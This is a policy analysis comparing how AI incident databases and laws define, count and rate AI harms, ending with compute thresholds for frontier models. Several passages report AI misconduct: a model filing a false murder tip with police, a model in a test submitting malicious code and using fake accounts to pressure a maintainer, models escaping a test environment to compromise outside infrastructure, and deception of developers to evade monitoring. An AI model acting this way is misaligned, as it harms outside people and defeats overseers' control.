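The founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) considered several other words before choosing "incident". According to AIID's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), "accidents" and "failures" left out deliberate harm, while "hazards" and "vulnerabilities" did not describe events. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) now defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The word "alleged" matters because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether each claim is true.

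The editors decide whether an AI system is implicated by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system does not have to be the main cause. The harm can be fairly small, such as an unjustified account suspension, but an annoyed user or a temporary outage is not enough.

AIID counts a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It counts a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. This rule excludes cases where a safeguard worked as designed, but identical behaviour by two robots can produce different counts.

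AIID files risks that have not yet led to an event as "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) attributes this second category to a backlog of submissions that did not meet the database's definition of an incident.

In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD instead defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to actual harm. The harm must be to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. There is no minimum severity, although the OECD has a separate category for serious incidents. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to the same harms.

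The OECD classifies near misses as hazards, so an event that AIID counts as an incident may not be an incident under the OECD's definition. Adding the OECD's hazards to its incidents does not give AIID's total either, because the hazards also include risks in a system's design that AIID would classify as issues.

The OECD's monitor applies these definitions to news coverage, without requiring submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort clusters of articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. If the models classify articles about the same event differently, the event gets the most common label. The label therefore depends partly on how journalists describe the event. The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and is still applying it to older entries, so comparisons across that date need care.

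AIAAIC began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and its scope still reflects that. It covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its current definition of an incident requires a sudden event that becomes public, amounts to a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", and causes or could cause harm. An earlier version, quoted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), did not mention harm. The repository's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, also invites controversies in which a system's opacity contributed to a backlash. *Not My Voice!* (2024) notes that the repository also has categories for issues, systems and data, so not every entry is an incident.

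A stricter test of causation would shrink these totals. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, developed one that counts harm as AI harm only if it can be "directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system. Some incidents in the AI Incident Database don't pass this test, and the database publishes results both for its full collection and for the incidents that do.

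### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". These are events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

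Near misses do not count. The severity test is uneven because the item on fundamental rights omits the word "serious". On a literal reading, unlawfully rejecting one job applicant could qualify, while a broken finger might not.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to national authorities once they have established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

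The Act's original timetable applied this duty from 2 August 2026. That date may no longer hold, because the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, largely to delay the rules for high-risk systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the amendment also carried Article 73's deadlines and fines over to Article 75, which covers the supervision of general-purpose AI systems.

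The guidance on what counts as a serious incident is also unsettled. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation that ran from 26 September to 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026.

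Since August 2025, a separate duty has covered providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". These providers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which the law identifies by the computing power used to train them. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

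1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
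4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not apply in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone is harmed. A spy copying a model's weights would not count as the first kind unless someone was injured as a result. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

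New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Minimum severity | Harms covered | Causal link | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | No | More than ordinary inconvenience | Harm to people, property or the environment, read broadly | Harm unlikely in the same form without the AI | Anyone, voluntarily |
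| OECD incident | Yes | None | Health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities, environment | Direct or indirect | No one; software scans the news |
| AIAAIC incident | No | A disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | No fixed list | Event causes or could cause harm | Anyone, voluntarily |
| EU serious incident | Yes | Serious, except for rights | Health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | Direct or indirect | Providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk |
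| California and New York critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Injury, catastrophe or greater catastrophic risk | Mainly death, injury and large-scale damage | Varies by kind of incident | Frontier developers |

The choice of definition also affects how many reporting laws a survey finds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* examined 20 jurisdictions outside the leading AI powers and, using the OECD's definition of a serious incident, found 27 provisions that impose or recommend a duty to report. None of the laws it examined has an equivalent of the frontier-model threshold in California's SB 53, so a survey that used that threshold would have found no such provisions.

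### Four events under five definitions

A chatbot conversation linked to a suicide is the most serious of the four test events. The second is a false tip about unsolved murders that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police site in July 2026. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam.

The third event happened the same month in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted.

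The last event is a wrong chatbot answer about how to vote, given to a tester who did not rely on it. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that in an October test, 14 percent of the answers seven chatbots gave about voting logistics were wrong or outdated.

An asterisk in the table marks a judgement call.

| Event | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC | EU | California and New York |
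|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Incident | Incident* | Incident | Serious incident* | No |
| Police tip | Incident* | Hazard | Incident* | No | No |
| Software project | Incident* | Hazard* | Incident* | No | No* |
| Voting answer | Issue | Hazard* | Issue* | No | No |
| Incidents counted | 3 | 1, or 4 with hazards | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The suicide is the only event with an obvious harm, but it is hard to establish whether the chatbot contributed to it. AIID can record it based on a credible allegation. The OECD's definition requires the chatbot to have contributed at least indirectly, which a family and a company may dispute for years. Under EU law, the classification also depends on the product, because a general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, though the provider might still have to report the death under the rules for models with systemic risk. California's law does not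 cover a single death unless it involves tampering with or theft of the model's weights, a loss of control, or a catastrophic risk.

Whether the police tip counts as an incident depends on how close it came to causing harm. A false lead in a murder case could have directed suspicion at an innocent person, and Claude had no control over how the police handled the tip, so AIID's rule on near harm seems to apply. An editor could still reasonably treat one spam message as a routine nuisance. AIID normally excludes errors that stay inside testing, but this tip reached a real police force.

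The software project is a stronger case of near harm. AIID's guide allows a failed attack to count if a real target was credibly at risk and something independent prevented the damage. Under the OECD's definitions, the case is an incident rather than a hazard if the maintainer's lost time and the pressure from fake accounts count as harm. California's deception clause probably does not apply, because it covers deception of the developer and the model deceived an outside maintainer.

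The voting answer would count as an incident in all three databases if it had caused a voter to miss an election. Perset and Aranda would classify that harm under infrastructure in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and under harm to communities elsewhere. But someone who went to the wrong polling place might never tell a reporter that a chatbot was to blame, so databases built from public reports are likely to miss many such cases, whatever definition they use.

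### The dispute over near misses

The case for counting near misses is that they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that aviation and healthcare collect them for that reason. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats this as a policy gap and scores countries partly on whether their reporting rules explicitly cover near misses.

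Suppose a type of AI agent normally causes 200 near misses and two injuries a year, and then a flawed update doubles the risk. Near misses rise to about 400, far too many to be due to chance. Injuries rise to about four, but about one year in seven would have four or more even without the update. A regulator who counted only injuries might need several years to notice the problem.

The case against counting near misses is that it requires a judgment about harm that did not happen. Two careful editors can agree on every fact about the police tip and still disagree about how close it came to causing harm. A count of near misses also rises when people look harder for them, so a company that reviews its logs thoroughly can appear more dangerous than one that doesn't. A minister who has to tell parliament how many people AI injured last year would overstate the number by including near misses.

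Excluding near misses makes the total easier to interpret, provided they are still published separately. The total will still include unverified harms, because AIID's entries are allegations and the OECD's come from news reports that it does not verify. The causal link in a suicide can also be harder to establish than the facts of a near miss.

Sources also disagree on whether a near miss is an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "hazard" for a dangerous condition in a system, and "incident" for both near misses and events that cause harm. The OECD treats a near miss as a kind of hazard. An official who asks two organisations for "incidents excluding hazards" could therefore receive near misses from one and none from the other.

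### When the label has a price

A company may gain a reputation for openness by calling an event an incident in a research post, but using the same word in a legal filing can prompt questions from a regulator or help someone suing the company. Failing to report an incident can also hurt the company, so legal liability does not always reduce the number of reports.

A company might think an event has a 30 percent chance of meeting the legal definition and, if it doesn't report the event, a 50 percent chance of being discovered by the regulator. If the fine for not reporting is €1 million, the expected fine is 0.3 × 0.5 × €1 million, or €150,000. Reporting is cheaper if the report costs €50,000 to prepare. If the report would also add €200,000 to the company's expected losses in court, silence is cheaper. Doubling the fine would make reporting cheaper again. If the company chooses the cheaper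 option each time, the official count includes the event in the first and third cases but not the second, even though the event is the same.

Because the definitions are vague, the 30 percent depends on legal interpretation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of undefined terms in the EU's definition. Interpretations also differ on an event in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026) doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act required a report.

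The Commission has not settled whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. Article 73 applies to systems placed on the EU market, which a model still in internal testing may not be. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Act's coverage was unclear, and that by October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both companies in late November.

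OpenAI's report suggests that companies do not always choose the narrowest reading. So does Anthropic's decision to publish the Philadelphia case, which none of the legal definitions clearly covers. But both cases involved outside organisations that might have discovered the events themselves, so the cases provide little evidence of how companies treat events that only their own staff can see.

Wei and Heim argue that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because the threat of fines discourages people from volunteering information. The Commission's draft guidance lists both early warning and accountability among its aims, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The Commission has tried to ease the conflict for general-purpose models by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should encourage reporting, but a claimant's lawyer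 could still use the facts in a report to decide what evidence to seek.

Companies also cannot report what they have not noticed. Philadelphia's police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of production incidents. A company with few staff reading complaints could miss many of the incidents that people report and truthfully give a low number.

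Comparing companies by their self-reported incidents risks rewarding those that search least for incidents or interpret the law most narrowly. Trends can also mislead, because New York's reporting duty could increase the number of official reports in 2027 even if AI systems become no more dangerous.

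## From incident counts to rates of harm

After a database defines an incident, its editors or software still have to count incidents from reports, which are news articles or court filings. One incident can have many reports. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident, according to tracker figures cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

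Some AI incidents get far more news coverage than others. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI risks in the news, groups 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. The average incident has 4.87 reports, but about 30 percent have only one, and a small number have far more than the average. A count of reports therefore reflects what journalists found newsworthy more than how often AI systems did harm.

### How one case becomes several entries

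The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The monitor's software compares each new event with the ten most similar entries and can merge matches, but it misses some. Suppose a chatbot's advice injures a man in March, he sues in June and the company settles the following January. If the software misses the connections, the monitor will list one injury as three entries across two calendar years.

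*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) treats later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. It combines AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor into 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor alone. The monitor had listed 9,218 incidents a few months earlier, so screening and merging removed at least a third of its entries.

A total for 2025 also includes some harm that began in 2024 or earlier, because the date in the database is often months after the harm began. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of these incidents it was at least 485 days.

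Composite stories distort the count in the other direction. An article about a pattern, such as a professional body's warning about chatbots, can become a single entry even if it covers thousands of cases or describes no particular case.

### Chatbots and self-harm

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these problems matter for one type of harm. It considers conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and examines in how many of these a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

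| What they counted or estimated | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| AIID, assessed harm count | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000 or more |
| Harmful conversations, modelled | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
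| All relevant conversations, modelled | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |

Most of the OECD monitor's 77 entries for 2025 were duplicates or composite stories. Of AIID's 12 entries, three described safety tests and three were composites. The researchers had a language model estimate how many cases each entry covered, so the harm count of 110,025 is not a count of people known to have hurt themselves. Nearly all of it comes from two composites, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm.

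Once cleaned, both databases show individual cases tripling, but the starting counts in 2024 were so low that one or two more cases that year would have changed the result.

### From a total to a rate

To estimate how often chatbots responded badly, Mengesha and colleagues needed the exposure, which here is the number of conversations in which the harm could have occurred. No company publishes it, so they built an estimate in three steps:

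1. They scaled ChatGPT's weekly user count up to all chatbots, using shares of web traffic, and took 18 percent of the result as American. This gave 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied by 0.15 percent, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.
3. They multiplied by the share of undesired replies, inferred from OpenAI's tests of its own models. This was about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

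The first two steps give the exposure, and the third gives the harm. The rate was 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.60 in 2024 and 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33 in 2025, a fall of 44 percent. (The paper prints the ratio of the 2025 rate to the 2024 rate upside down, as "3/1.7 = 0.55". It should be 1.7/3, or about 0.57; the totals give 0.56.) The number of harmful conversations rose, but each relevant conversation became less likely to be harmful.

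The user counts hardly affect this rate. Each month's count appears in both the harm and the exposure, so it cancels out and affects only that month's weight. Duplicate accounts could inflate both totals and leave the rate almost unchanged. The rate depends mainly on OpenAI's assessment of its own models' replies, which the researchers applied to every chatbot.

That is a big assumption. Suppose a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 were with other companies' chatbots, and those chatbots had not improved. The rate would then be ⅔ × 0.33 + ⅓ × 0.60, or about 0.42, and the number of harmful conversations would be about 5 million. Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. The average may also hide a different trend among teenagers, who are involved in most of the prominent suicide cases and use companion chatbots heavily.

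Mengesha and colleagues give a weight of 58.6 percent to exposure having risen while the rate of harm fell, 9.8 percent to both having risen, and 31.6 percent to the data being too uncertain to decide. These weights depend on rough guesses that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. They also treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, even though they calculated one from the other. This exaggerates the uncertainty that user counts add to the rate, but a flaw in OpenAI's assessments could still overturn the result.

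### Four categories, and when to abstain

The framework sorts harms by whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: urgent attention | Mitigating: close monitoring |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: targeted measures | Receding: continue current strategy |

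The self-harm case is classed as "mitigating" even though there were an estimated 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024. A falling rate also doesn't prove that safeguards caused the fall, because new users might ask easier questions.

Mengesha and colleagues advise against classifying a harm if the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, or if experts can't agree on one. Their software does not report a trend from an incident database if either year has fewer than three full matches. By that rule, AIID's two matches for 2024 were too few to establish a trend in self-harm.

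They gave no rate for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition or for deepfake investment scams. Campaigners and journalists document a handful of these arrests a year, but there is no national inventory of how often state and local police run facial recognition searches. For the scams, the assessed harm count for 2025 ranged from 23 to 970,166. The number of attempts is unknown because there is no register of them and few people report the ones that fail.

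Forcing these cases into one of the four categories would present a guess as a finding, and treating the lack of data as a lack of harm would be worse. A minister who wants an answer may find "unclassifiable" unhelpful, but can at least see from it what data to collect, such as the number of police searches.

### Crashes per million miles

Exposure is easier to measure for automated cars, because the natural unit is miles driven. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. Mengesha and colleagues took 537 crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025 from these reports. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

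Even the mileage used to calculate these rates is partly a guess. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how far their vehicles travel, and that the agency does not adjust its crash counts for distance. For 2025, the researchers estimated the industry's total mileage by scaling up the figure announced by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49 and 68 percent. Using only one of those estimates would give a rate of 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, both below the 2024 rate.

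The crash count has a bigger problem, because the reporting rules changed partway through 2025. An amended order took effect on 16 June. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the new rule for crashes that cause only property damage, without an airbag deployment, a tow-away or similar consequences. Companies must report such a crash only if at least one of these conditions holds:

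- they expect the damage to exceed $1,000
- the automated car was the only vehicle involved
- the automated car struck another vehicle or an object

The law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of another driver hitting an automated car and causing less than $1,000 of damage. Companies had to report that crash under the old order but not under the new one. The new order also generally ended the requirement that several companies report the same crash.

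Mengesha and colleagues don't mention this break in series and rate their confidence in the crash data as high. The new rule probably explains some of the fall in the crash rate. If the rate had stayed at 9.4, there would have been about 1,760 crashes in 2025, so to explain the whole fall, the rule would have had to remove about 740 crashes from the data in only six and a half months. Comparing only crashes that set off an airbag would avoid most of the problem, since companies had to report those under both versions of the rule.

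The change makes sense for NHTSA's own purpose. The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, and in its experience reports of "fender benders" rarely help find them. It rejected requests to widen the reporting rules, and noted that having to report near misses would add to companies' burden.

Comparisons with human drivers depend even more on the definition of a crash. NHTSA's order covers any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, any property damage, injury or death. It also covers another vehicle's collision if the automated car allegedly contributed to it without touching anything. Figures for human drivers often come from police records, which miss many minor collisions because nobody calls the police.

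Suppose human drivers have ten collisions per million miles, and the police record four of them. Automated cars have six, all of which their operators report, but only three are serious enough that the police would have recorded them. Comparing the operators' six with the police's four makes the automated cars look 50 percent more dangerous. Using either definition for both groups makes them look safer, with 40 percent fewer collisions in total or 25 percent fewer that the police would record. A fair comparison also needs similar roads, since a car that drives only in cities meets more pedestrians and cyclists than one on a motorway.

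### Which harms reach a database

No equivalent of a crash-reporting order covers most AI harms, so databases rely on the press. Before a harm enters a public database, someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it. The database's staff then have to find the report and decide that it meets their definition. If half of all cases pass each of these six stages, the database contains one harm in 64. If better press coverage raises the share passing one stage from 50 to 75 percent, the count rises by half even though the amount of harm hasn't changed.

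Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to catch dramatic harms to individual English speakers, such as a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media. They expect databases to be much more likely to miss a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not widely spoken. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event anyone could report. Companies do little to fill these gaps; they reported fewer than 2 percent of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with securities filings.

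Media bias distorts growth rates only if it changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, identifies two ways AIID's coverage may be changing. Growing public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to the study, underreporting is probably the much larger effect. If so, AIID's totals understate the growth in harm.

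### The yearly total in policy documents

The best-known yearly totals appear in Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the Index, reports that AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The chapter refers to "reported" or "documented" incidents, acknowledges a tilt towards English-language media, and notes that AIID keeps revising its totals for past years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) gives the same warning about revisions beside an earlier version of the series.

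The AI Index also reports a sharp rise in the OECD monitor's count, which peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two databases probably draw on many of the same news stories, and a surge of press interest would raise both counts.

UNU, the UN's university, repeats the rise from 233 to 362 incidents in its summary of the AI Index, under a heading about trust "not keeping pace" with benchmark scores. The figures are accurate, but readers could easily conclude that AI systems had become less safe. That conclusion would hold only if use had grown by less than 55 percent and the share of harms reaching the database had stayed about the same. ChatGPT's weekly user count nearly tripled during 2025, which shows how quickly use can outgrow recorded incidents, although it is a poor denominator for a database that also covers cars and facial recognition.

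As with the UN university's summary of research on ChatGPT use, there is no sign that a government based a decision on this one, so it is weak evidence that incident counts mislead policymakers.

The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* found that the number of reported incidents was rising, but that incidents were a stable share of all the AI-related news events the OECD's system detected. This suggests that much of the increase reflects more news about AI. It doesn't show that the risk per use is stable, because the share is measured against news events, which can grow faster or more slowly than use.

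A theme's share of coverage can also fall while harm increases. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks whether each theme's share is growing. If reports on one theme rose from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, its share would fall from 10% to 5% even though the number of reports had grown by 50%.

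### What a biased count can still show

Defenders of incident databases can reply that the databases were never meant to measure rates. One confirmed wrongful arrest shows that police can jail an innocent person because of a faulty face match. A legislator deciding whether to require a second check before an arrest may not need to know how often this happens. Databases are also good at revealing kinds of harm that nobody had thought to look for, which a survey with fixed questions would miss.

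Mengesha and colleagues add that incident databases set a lower bound on harm. This is right if the entries are genuine and describe separate cases. The OECD monitor's 77 entries on self-harm do not establish 77 cases, and many AIID entries are allegations. Removing duplicate and unverified entries can leave a bound so low that it gives almost no indication of scale. For self-harm in 2025, the bound was a handful of cases, compared with a modelled estimate of 4 million harmful conversations.

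Lower bounds for two years also don't show whether the true number of cases rose or fell, or by how much. If there were at least two cases in 2024 and at least six in 2025, the true number could still have fallen from 1,000 to 500.

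## What counts as a capable model

The heaviest duties in AI law fall on developers of the most capable models, so lawmakers need a rule for identifying those models. The EU and California both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as posing "systemic risk", unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

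Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. An earlier definition required a place in the top five. Epoch also keeps a much longer list of "notable" models, which Stanford University uses to compare countries.

### From parameters and data to operations

A language model's parameters are essentially its weights. For each token of training text, a computer needs roughly two operations per parameter to run the model and four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this approximation for large models that use all their parameters on every token.

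| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |

These figures match two of Meta's Llama models. The smaller one would have crossed the EU threshold if Meta had trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission allows either method and accepts an error of up to 30 percent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

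Outsiders' estimates are much rougher. Epoch rates each of its own as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. An estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ with a tenfold margin spans 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶, which includes both legal thresholds.

When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 2 × 10²⁵ operations and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵, when Qwen actually took 7.9 × 10²⁴. Both estimates were above the EU threshold, although both models were below it.

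### Fixed and moving thresholds

Epoch has identified 33 public models that took at least 10²⁵ operations, and another 22 that it thinks fell short but can't rule out. The newest models on the list date from about mid-2025, so the current number is certainly higher. Epoch gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33, which is enough to compare three rules:

| Rule | Models that qualify, out of 25 |
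|---|---|
| At least 10²⁵ operations | 25 |
| At least a tenth of the largest model's compute | 6 |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | 2 |

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how these counts will grow. They projected that the world's total computing power for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release. They then divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

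| Year | Total above 10²⁵ by year end | Total above 10²⁶ by year end | New models within a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch's partial count for mid-2025 is consistent with the first row. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts roughly agree for the end of 2026, but both rely on Epoch's data on notable models, so they could share errors. Those data miss many models well below the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³, but only 156 of them were notable.

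The threshold that moves with the largest training run gives a much steadier count. Comparing 165 with 15 exaggerates the difference, though, because the fixed-threshold columns are running totals and the last column counts each year separately. The medians imply that about 22 new models crossed 10²⁵ in 2025 and that about 48 will in 2028. That yearly count still more than doubles, while the count under the moving threshold stays almost flat.

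A regulator with enough staff to examine 15 models a year would find the moving threshold easier to plan for. But a developer can't be sure where the threshold is if a competitor is secretly training a larger model. One enormous training run could also free every other company from its duties. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a larger model comes out.

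The AI Act combines a fixed threshold with a standard that changes over time. The threshold is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission does not treat that level as fixed. OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the threshold but no longer close to the most advanced models.

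*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will have passed that threshold by the end of 2026, so the Commission would soon have to raise it again. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year.

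### When a new version is a new model

The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. Pre-training is the stage in which a model gains its general abilities from a huge amount of data. Epoch's forecast also counts training runs, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, as one.

Epoch's list of record-setting models has separate entries for GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released within five months. If all four came from one pre-training run, the EU would count them as one model. Effort settings create a similar difference. A model that users can run at low, medium or high effort has the same parameters each time, so a compute rule counts it once, but a table of test scores may list it three times. Higher effort uses more computing when somebody runs the model, which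 doesn't count towards training compute even if it makes the answers much better.

When another company modifies the model, the Commission generally regards that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, that means more than 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or further training on over 5.2 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify. Thousands of companies could therefore sell their own versions of a model without adding to the count.

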